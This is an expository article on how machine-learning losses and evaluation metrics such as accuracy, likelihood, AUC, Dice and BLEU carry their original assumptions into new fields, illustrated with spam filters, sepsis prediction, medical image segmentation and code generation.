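# Metrics and loss functions that travel with machine-learning methods into new domains

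## Losses, metrics and why they travel with a method

Machine learning is a family of methods for building a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A *loss function* is the quantity that training reduces. An *evaluation metric* is the score people use to judge the finished model or compare it with others. Both depend on an assumption about what counts as a good result, and that assumption usually dates from the field where the method was developed. Methods often move to new fields, and their losses and metrics tend to move with them. For example, networks built for text are now applied to protein sequences, and scores built for translation are now used to grade computer code. An *inherited metric* is a metric or loss that reached a new field in this way, without anyone there having chosen it for the job.

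### A spam filter as the example

A spam filter estimates the probability that an e-mail is spam and blocks the message if that probability is above some threshold. Engineers train the filter on messages that a person has already labelled, using a loss that penalises probabilities far from the correct label. They commonly report the filter's accuracy, which is the share of messages it classified correctly.

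The owner of the mailbox, however, wants to see every message that matters and lose little time on the rest. This is the *target*, the outcome wanted in a given use. It can't be measured from a few thousand old messages, so accuracy serves as a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the target. A *validation study* checks whether the proxy is a good substitute. For example, one could give each of five groups of users a different filter for a month, record the lost mail and wasted time, and see whether the more accurate filters also served their users better. In fields such as medicine, validation studies more often compare the proxy with expert judgement.

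### Accuracy: every error costs the same

Ranking spam filters by accuracy assumes that blocking a job offer is as bad as letting an advertisement through, because each mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested what happens when one mistake is worse than the other. They mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list and trained a naive Bayes filter, a simple classifier that treats the words of a message as independent clues. They defined λ as the number of missed spam messages that do as much harm as one blocked legitimate message. The filter blocks a message only if its probability of being spam exceeds λ/(1+λ).

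The right λ depends on what happens to a blocked message. If the system deletes it, λ = 999 is reasonable, since most people would find losing a real message unacceptable. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000), a companion experiment on personal mail, describes a system that instead returns the message to the sender and asks them to resend it to a private address, with a small riddle to keep robots out. In that case λ = 9 seems fair, or even λ = 1 if the recipient does not care about the extra work for the sender.

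For each setting of λ, the researchers scored the filter by counting every legitimate message as λ messages, so wrongly blocking one counted as λ errors. At λ = 1, which is ordinary accuracy, the best version scored 97.1% and using no filter scored 83.4%. At λ = 999, the plain version scored 99.91% and no filter scored 99.98%. The reported recall and precision imply that the plain version wrongly blocked about two of the 2,412 legitimate messages. Its ordinary accuracy was still near 96%, well above the 83.4% for no filter, but at λ = 999 a user would be better off without it. Versions that first reduced each word to its base form did beat no filter at λ = 999, but only with exactly 300 word features and the full training set. The researchers concluded that the filter was not viable where blocked mail is deleted.

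Accuracy doesn't account for the consequences of an error. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, points out that researchers deliberately leave such details out of their metrics so that they can compare numbers across fields. She considers the comparison illusory, because the same number can mean different things in different fields. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while a person about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more.

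### Squared error: the average outcome

Other models predict a number instead of a category. Suppose someone wants to forecast how many spam messages will arrive tomorrow, when 10 arrive on nine days out of ten and 110 arrive on the other day, for a mean of 20. The squared error of a forecast $x$ is $(x-y)^2$, where $y$ is the number that arrives. The average squared error is 900 for a forecast of 20 and 1,000 for a forecast of 10, so 20 is the better forecast. Under absolute error, $|x-y|$, 10 is better, with an average error of 10 compared with 18 for a forecast of 20.

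The reason for the first result takes one line. For an uncertain outcome $Y$,

$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-x)^2 .$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when $x$ equals the mean. So a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which may be a value that never occurs, like the 20 messages in the example. For absolute error, the best forecast is the median, the value with half the probability on either side.

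A mismatch between forecast and metric can put a poor forecaster ahead of a good one. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared a "statistician", who knew the process and forecast its true mean each day, with a "pessimist", who forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 to 7.61), but the pessimist had the lower absolute error (0.96 to 0.97). The price distribution was heavily skewed, with a median less than half its mean, and the best forecast under absolute error is the median, not the mean. When the statistician was told the score in advance and forecast the median instead, her absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters which score will apply, or naming the property wanted (a mean, a median, a particular quantile) and using a score that fits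 it.

### Likelihood: the whole distribution

A *likelihood* is the probability, or probability density, that a model assigns to the observed data. Researchers usually report its logarithm, because the logarithm turns a product over thousands of examples into a sum. Training minimises the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the log-likelihood with its sign changed. If a spam filter gave a message a 0.99 probability of being spam and it was spam, the penalty is $-\ln 0.99$, about 0.01. If the message was legitimate, the penalty for this confident mistake is $-\ln 0.01$, about 4.6.

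Maximising the average log-likelihood brings the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data, in one particular sense of "close". Write $p$ for the true distribution of the data and $q_\theta$ for the model, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q_\theta$ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) splits it in two:

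$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta) = E_p\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\right] = E_p[\log p(x)] - E_p[\log q_\theta(x)] .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$, so maximising the expected log-likelihood, $E_p[\log q_\theta(x)]$, also minimises the divergence. The distribution $p$ is unknown, but the average of $\log q_\theta(x_i)$ over a sample of real data estimates that expectation.

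*Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is the second term with its minus sign, $-E_p[\log q_\theta(x)]$. It is therefore the same objective under another name, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes for models of text. Its minimum is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that no model can remove, rather than zero. For this reason *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) prefers the KL divergence as a measure of error, though the two differ only by a constant.

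In the mailing-list corpus, 16.6% of messages were spam. A filter that gives every message a 0.166 probability of being spam has an average penalty of 0.45, compared with 0.69 for a filter that always answers 0.5 and 0.77 for one that always answers 0.01. The filter that answers with the true frequency therefore has the lowest penalty of the three. At a threshold of 0.5, all three have the same accuracy, 83.4%, because they let every message through.

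Squared error is a special case too. Suppose that the model's prediction for a number $y$ is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, with mean μ and a fixed width σ. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) works out, the negative log-likelihood is then

$$-\log q(y) = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

With σ fixed, only the squared error depends on the prediction. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives absolute error in the same way. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) concludes more generally that the right loss depends on the prediction task. Training on squared error doesn't require Gaussian errors, because the mean minimizes expected squared error either way. But the model then predicts only the mean, not the spread around it or the chance of an extreme value.

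Likelihood is a sensible default when a user wants the distribution itself. No prediction has a higher expected log-likelihood than the true distribution, from which one can compute a mean, a quantile or the chance of a rare event. A spam filter with correct probabilities works at any λ if its threshold is adjusted to match. In data compression, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 also equals the average number of bits needed to store the data without loss, using a code built from the model, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) recall in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*.

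The argument is weaker when the model cannot match the data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data drawn from a mixture of several. Maximum likelihood produced a wide curve that covered all the data but also put a lot of probability where there was none. Two other measures of distance produced a narrower curve that fitted one cluster and missed the others. A compression program needs the wide curve, because data with almost no probability take many bits to store, but someone who wants one plausible picture may prefer the narrow one.

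### Rank correlation

Most validation studies report a *rank correlation*, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how similarly two quantities rank the same items. Here are five imaginary filters, ranked once by accuracy and once by how well they served their users.

| Filter | Rank by accuracy | Rank by users | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
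| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's version uses the squared differences, which add up to 4. For $n$ items without ties it is $1 - 6 \times (\text{sum}) / (n(n^2-1))$, which here gives $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Kendall's version counts pairs. Eight of the ten possible pairs are in the same order in both columns and two (A with B, D with E) are reversed, which gives $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. The same data can thus give quite different values, so a reader has to know which version a study used.

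If filter A, the most accurate, instead comes last with users while the other four keep their order, Spearman's correlation drops to 0 and Kendall's to 0.2. Neither takes account of the size of the gaps, so a filter in last place counts the same whether it is slightly worse than the others or disastrous. Five items are also very few. Of their 120 possible orderings, 8 reach a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random ordering would do so about once in fifteen tries.

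A good correlation also depends on which models were studied. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment by Gerhard and colleagues (2013), in which the log-likelihoods of some image models correlated with how well their samples fooled human observers. The images were small patches, and all the models had been trained to minimise KL divergence. Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation might disappear for models trained with a different objective, or even just for another set of models.

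### How a method is reused

A method usually reaches a new field as a bundle of architecture (the layout of the network), code, loss, metric and reporting conventions that make new results comparable with old ones. Software makes the whole bundle easy to adopt. For example, Hugging Face's documentation page *ESM* covers protein models from Meta that learn by masked language modelling, a text technique in which training hides parts of a sequence and the model predicts what is missing. When a user then adds a new task, the default loss is mean squared error for a single output and cross-entropy for several classes. The page's code samples give the protein model English sentences, and the page mentions GLUE, a set of tests of English comprehension, as a typical use.

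A reused loss can still be changed. NVIDIA's *ESM-2 Fine-tuning*, a guide to further training of the same protein models, includes a loss for predicting a number. Its code inherits from the loss of BERT, a well-known text model, and the programmer overrides one step to compute squared errors. The edit is deliberate, but squared error is another general-purpose default.

The advice in software manuals can be better than the defaults. *Metrics and scoring*, in the manual for the widely used library scikit-learn, tells readers to start from the ultimate use of a prediction, decide which property of the outcome they need, and pick a score to match. But according to scikit-learn's *ClassifierMixin*, the library scores classifiers by accuracy unless someone changes the default.

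Journals and conferences have defaults as well. Gneiting counted the scores used in journals in 2008 and found squared error in 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review*. He also cites a 2007 survey of businesses in which 9% of respondents used squared error and 44% used absolute percentage error. Wagstaff looked at the 2011 papers of a leading machine-learning conference and found that one of the 148 with experiments interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025), in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, advise choosing metrics by the needs of the application and not by convention. On their own chemistry benchmark, the ranking of the models changed when they used a different metric, or even just combined the scores differently.

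What a mismatch does, and what it costs to repair, depends on which part of the bundle moved.

Sometimes only the metric travels. A team might train a spam filter with a suitable loss but then rank it by accuracy out of habit. The ranking may then be wrong even if the filter is good. If the team has kept the outputs, it can rescore them with a better metric without retraining, but it may already have discarded a good model because of a misleading score. BLEU, for example, is a translation metric that researchers applied to computer code.

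When a new field borrows only the loss, it judges the model by its own metric, but the assumption behind the loss still shapes what the model learns. For example, a robot's designers may train a model to predict the next movement by likelihood, then judge the robot by whether it finishes its task. They can see from this metric that something is wrong, but not necessarily that the loss is the cause. To fix the problem, they have to change the loss and train the model again, or at least fine-tune it, which means training the existing model further.

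The same quantity can serve as both loss and metric. Biologists, for example, train a protein model on likelihood and then use likelihood to rank mutations. scikit-learn recommends using a single score for training and evaluation, which is sound advice if the score matches the target. If it doesn't, progress in training still counts as progress in evaluation because both use the same score, and the mismatch tends to go unnoticed until someone compares the score with an outside measurement, such as a laboratory test of the mutated proteins.

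## Accuracy and overlap scores in medical diagnosis and imaging

A diagnostic model works much like a spam filter. It estimates each patient's probability of disease and flags those above a threshold. Researchers who brought such models into medicine often kept accuracy as the score. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), accuracy was the metric reported most often in image-classification papers at MICCAI 2023, a large conference on medical image computing. But many diseases are far rarer than spam, and missing one usually does more harm than a false alarm.

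### Accuracy when the disease is rare

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 200 and a clinic tests 20,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. A program that always answers "healthy" is right 19,900 times, an accuracy of 99.5%, but detects none of the ill people. Suppose the clinic instead uses a test with a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it detects 90% of ill people, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it gives a negative result for 90% of healthy people.

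| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 1,990 | 2,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 17,910 | 17,920 |

The accuracy of this test is 90%, so it ranks below the program that finds nobody. Only 90 of its 2,080 alarms are correct, which gives a *positive predictive value* of about 4%. Still, a person with an alarm is almost nine times as likely to be ill as a person picked at random, which may well justify a cheap second test. The value of the first test depends on what happens to the 1,990 healthy people with alarms, and on how bad it is for the 10 ill people it misses.

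As with spam, accuracy is a sound choice if both kinds of error do equal harm. It is also easier to interpret when the classes are balanced. If half the patients are ill, a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so 90% is clearly an achievement.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call a measure *proper* if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Accuracy meets this condition at a threshold of 0.5, which is the right threshold when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. At other thresholds, a model with wrong probabilities can score higher.

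Researchers who distrust accuracy often use the F1 score instead, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 leaves out the healthy people who correctly test negative, and its value depends on which group is called "positive". For the test in the table, F1 is 0.08 if "ill" is the positive class and 0.95 if "healthy" is.

### The area under the ROC curve

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", and the receiver was originally a radar set. The engineers and psychologists who developed signal detection theory in the 1940s and 1950s wanted to measure how well an operator could tell a real echo from noise. With the same equipment, a nervous operator reports more aircraft than a cautious one but also raises more false alarms. The researchers plotted the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every level of caution to separate the quality of the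 signal from the caution of the operator. Radiologists later used the ROC curve to compare imaging techniques and the people who read the images.

The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two ill patients score 0.8 and 0.3, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not require choosing a threshold, and making the disease rarer does not in itself change it, since every pair still contains one ill and one healthy patient.

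Because only the order matters, the AUC can be high even when the probabilities are wrong. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a group of 894 women. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but a surgeon who followed the model would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk. Catching this error requires checking *calibration*, for example whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease.

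### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to a large share of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

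Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and at the hospital's alert threshold the model missed 1,709 of them, for a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so doctors would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already started treating many of the patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert. These counts imply an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 93% for a model that never raises an alert.

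Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained in the university's article that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the same hospital to test how the AUC changed with the timing of the scores they counted. The AUC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge and 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded every score from after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order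 for antibiotics or a blood culture. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published on its positive impact on patients. The model could help patients even with a low AUC, because a reminder may speed up treatment that a doctor was already considering, but a study of patient outcomes is needed to find out whether it does.

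Michigan had paused the alerts by the time these results appeared. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* states that it did so in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported too many alerts. Results elsewhere were similar on average. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, the pooled AUC from three studies of the model was 0.65. Performance differed greatly between hospitals, though. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

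Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. The second version beat the first at every site. The table gives positive predictive value at an alert threshold where the model detects 60% of sepsis cases. The last column gives the number of alerts staff would have to handle at that threshold to catch one case that begins within 12 hours.

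| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but only the third-highest share of correct alarms, because sepsis was rarest there. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model locally and plan for false alarms. They did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

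Even the new version's AUC depends heavily on whether it is calculated per patient or per prediction. Most studies give each patient a single score, the highest before sepsis begins, but staff see alerts throughout a stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. With hourly predictions of whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Scoring once per stay leaves out earlier false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them.

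When Wong, Currey and colleagues scored individual predictions, they found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours. This may be partly because their four sites, unlike the Boston hospitals, had tuned the model to local data.

### Net benefit

A hospital that is deciding whether to switch on a model needs to know whether its alarms will do more good than harm. *Net benefit* puts both on one scale. If $n$ is the number of patients, TP the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and $t$ the threshold, then

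$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t} .$$

The threshold reflects how bad one error is relative to the other, like λ for the spam filter. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Each false alarm therefore counts one ninth as much as a correct alarm. Missed cases don't appear in the formula, but each one lowers the result because it means one fewer correct alarm.

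Of the 894 women in the ADNEX data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model correctly flagged 414 of them and falsely flagged 164 women with benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. The net benefit is 0 if nobody has advanced surgery and 0.43 if everybody does. The model's small gain over advanced surgery for everybody reflects two differences: 296 women with benign tumours would be spared the advanced operation, and 20 women with cancer would have the more conservative one. The 10% threshold counts finding one cancer as worth sparing nine women unnecessary advanced surgery, so sparing 296 women is worth about as much as finding 33 cancers, which outweighs the 20 missed.

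Accuracy can fall when a model becomes more useful. ADNEX underestimated the risk in this group, where 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, the model caught more cancers but raised more false alarms, and its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The change is an improvement if missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as that threshold implies, but not if both errors count the same, as they do in accuracy.

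The same calculation can be applied to the 2021 sepsis study. Based on its counts, the alerts were better than no alerts only if a hospital would accept more than about 7 false alarms for each case found. If it would accept more than about 17, it would do better to treat every patient as high-risk. Even this narrow range overstates the model's usefulness, because the count of cases found includes patients whom doctors were already treating.

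The final version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December. It assesses 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe purely statistical performance or fully account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only F1 met neither. The guidance recommends that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the disease. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a threshold range of 5% to 40%.

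The guidance thus keeps the AUC, although several researchers have called it misleading for rare diseases and prefer the area under a curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the seriousness of an error depends on the medical decision, not on how rare the disease is in the population. They also object that the alternative, like F1, leaves out the healthy people whom a model correctly clears. On this view, MetroHealth's 0.92 fairly measures how well the model ranks patients, but it does not mean that most alarms will be right.

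### Overlap scores for medical images

Besides classifying scans and drafting reports about them, image models do *segmentation*, which means marking which parts of an image belong to an organ or a tumour. Accuracy is nearly useless for this task. In a scan of 10 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), of which 1,050 are tumour, a model that marks nothing is 99.99% accurate.

Researchers mostly use the Dice score instead. The ecologist Lee Dice published the formula in 1945 to measure how often two species occur in the same places. In imaging, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) defines it, $A$ is the region marked by the model and $B$ the region marked by an expert:

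$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} .$$

The Dice score is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It equals F1 computed over voxels, so it ignores true negatives, which here are the background voxels correctly left unmarked. Ignoring true negatives is a flaw when they are healthy patients, but it is useful in a scan because a segmentation that marks nothing scores 0 instead of getting credit for the background.

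A model can get a high Dice score while missing most of a patient's lesions. Suppose one lesion has 1,000 voxels and five others have 10 each. A model marks the large lesion perfectly and misses the other five. The overlap is 1,000 voxels, the model marked 1,000 and the expert marked 1,050, so the Dice score is 2,000/2,050, or about 0.98. A second model marks all five small lesions perfectly but only 800 voxels of the large one. Its score is 1,700/1,900, or about 0.89. The second model is better for a doctor who wants to know whether a cancer has spread, because it finds all six lesions.

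*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) collects many problems with these metrics. Two outlines can have the same Dice score although one follows the edge of an organ much more closely, which matters in radiotherapy. The same error also lowers the score more for small structures. Missing one voxel of a four-voxel structure lowers it to 0.86, while missing one voxel in a thousand barely changes it. Although nobody chose this, the score also penalises marking too few voxels more than marking too many. For a tumour of 100 voxels, marking 20 too many gives 0.91 and marking 20 too few gives 0.89.

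At the time of the study, the popular library TorchMetrics computed Dice by default over all the pixels in a data set at once, so good results on large structures in some images could hide failures on small structures in others.

### Metrics Reloaded

The pitfalls paper was half of a larger project. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) aimed to replace habit with explicit rules for choosing a metric. The researchers asked the organisers of 138 image-analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022 why they had chosen their metrics, and common practice was the reason in 24% of cases. In one example, a well-known 2018 competition on cell images called its new metric "mean average precision", already the name of a different, widely used metric, and influential later papers copied the mistake.

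The consortium used a Delphi process, in which experts answer rounds of surveys and a coordinating team revises the proposals after each round until enough experts agree. It involved 73 experts in fields from imaging to epidemiology, with five workshops and nine surveys between 2020 and 2022. Each of the ten parts of the final framework needed more than 75% agreement, and in the last round at most 7% disagreed with any part. For the list of pitfalls, 62 experts used a similar process and suggestions from the wider community to identify 37 sources of error.

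Reinke and colleagues sort these errors into three groups. Researchers may treat the task as the wrong kind of problem, for example by scoring lesion detection voxel by voxel. They may choose a metric that doesn't suit the medical question or the data. Or they may apply a suitable metric badly, such as by averaging over all images when one patient contributed far more than the others.

The framework starts with a "problem fingerprint", a list of questions about the task, such as how large the structures are, whether their edges matter, and whether one kind of error is worse than the other. Researchers follow the answers through a decision tree to a set of metrics. For segmentation, the framework usually recommends Dice or a closely related overlap score, together with a boundary score, such as the share of the surface that lies within a set tolerance of the expert's outline. If separate lesions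 matter, it also recommends counting how many the model found. For classifying whole images, it keeps the AUC as a default and adds a calibration check where the probabilities matter. It also recommends expected cost, a little-used metric that lets researchers set a separate penalty for each type of error.

Maier-Hein and colleagues also advise first choosing a metric that suits the medical question, then letting that choice guide the loss. Many segmentation models train on a loss derived from Dice, which is a common reason for evaluating them with Dice, but the consortium rejects it.

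The evidence for the framework is expert agreement, feedback from other researchers and a set of worked cases. The consortium acknowledges that there is no list of known "best" metrics to test it against. Some of its points can be checked without an experiment, by doing the arithmetic for the six lesions. It is harder to tell how often such errors have caused the wrong model to be ranked first or harmed a patient.

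### Why Dice and AUC remain in use

Dice works well for a single large organ such as the liver, where there are no small lesions to miss. Almost every segmentation paper reports it, so it also allows comparison with earlier work. A team that dropped it would have to rerun older models to compare them with its own.

The main argument for the AUC is that it doesn't depend on a threshold. A company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals doesn't know which threshold each will choose. At the four health systems that tested Epic's new version, the threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. The AUC can be used to compare two models before anyone has chosen a threshold or agreed on how much weight to give a false alarm. These are good reasons to keep reporting both scores, but a hospital still needs the other measures before it uses a model on patients.

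There is less evidence on whether practice has changed. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* found that Dice was the most reported segmentation metric in the MICCAI 2023 papers, at 94.8%. Christodoulou (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, described it as the community's primary metric. The MICCAI papers came out before the journal version of *Metrics Reloaded* in 2024, so they are better treated as a baseline than as evidence of its effect.

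More recent work suggests some change, at least among people who write about evaluation. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) covers 19 segmentation models and uses eight main metrics, six of which concern outlines or distances between surfaces. The 2026 survey that defines Dice above also recommends measuring boundary accuracy alongside overlap, though it still begins with Dice and cites eleven works that use it. There seems to be no count of ordinary conference papers after 2023 that would show whether their authors have made the same change.

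## BLEU from machine translation to computer code

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is an overlap score like Dice, but for text. It measures how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human one. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and it became the usual score for machine translation. Researchers later treated programming as a kind of translation, from Java to C# or from an English request to Python, and kept BLEU as the score. But a program can share nearly all its words with the reference and still not run, and a correct program may share few words with it.

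### How BLEU works

BLEU first splits a text into tokens, which are words, numbers and punctuation marks. An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The count is clipped, so an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Take this line of code as the reference:

`if ( x > 0 ) return x ;`

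The reference has nine tokens, two of them `x`. A candidate of nine `x`s would have a perfect $p_1$ without clipping, which reduces it to 2/9.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four tokens. The longer runs give some credit for word order. Precision alone would favour very short candidates, so a *brevity penalty*, BP, lowers the score of any candidate shorter than the reference. With $c$ for the length of the candidate and $r$ for that of the reference,

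$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

Suppose one model reverses the comparison to `x < 0`, which makes the code wrong, and another renames `x` to `y` throughout the program, which leaves the logic intact.

| | Comparison reversed (wrong) | Variable renamed (correct) |
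|---|---|---|
| Single tokens matched | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Runs of two | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Runs of three | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Runs of four | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The wrong program scores much higher because it differs from the reference by one token, while the correct program differs by two. A candidate that stops after `if ( x > 0 )` and does nothing scores 0.61, since every run of tokens in it matches the reference and it loses points only to the brevity penalty.

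Machine-translation researchers use BLEU under easier conditions than researchers who work on code. They apply it to a whole test set, adding up the matches over all sentences before calculating the score, so oddities in single sentences partly cancel out. They can also supply several reference translations, which allows for some variation in wording, whereas code datasets often have only one reference per task.

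### The evidence for BLEU in translation

In the 2002 study, BLEU's ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems correlated with human judgements, and BLEU distinguished human translations from machine ones. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) accepted that the correlation held in many cases but thought the field relied on BLEU too much. Researchers were claiming progress based on BLEU scores alone and tuning their systems to maximise them.

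BLEU can score a scrambled sentence as highly as the original. In one machine-translated sentence of 18 tokens, about a man boarding a plane to Miami, 10 of the 17 pairs of adjacent tokens matched a reference translation. Cutting the sentence at the seven pairs that did not match gives eight pieces. Reordering these pieces keeps every match, so at least 40,320 versions (8 × 7 × 6 and so on) score no lower than the original. One of them begins "which will he was , when taken Appeared calm".

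Callison-Burch and colleagues based their second argument on a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. Human judges ranked one of the seven Arabic-to-English entries first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped to produce that entry by choosing between machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems of the same type. BLEU explained 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning these six conveyed, but only 14% when the seventh was included. In a further test on French, BLEU also greatly underrated Systran, a translation program based on hand-written rules. They concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

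*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. It classes correlations of at least 0.85 as high and those between 0.70 and 0.85 as medium. These thresholds come from medicine, where a German institute uses them to decide whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's outcome.

For whole translation systems, most correlations were medium or high, but correlations were poor for individual translated texts and for language generation, where a program writes text from scratch or from data. Of six correlations for other kinds of language system, five were low.

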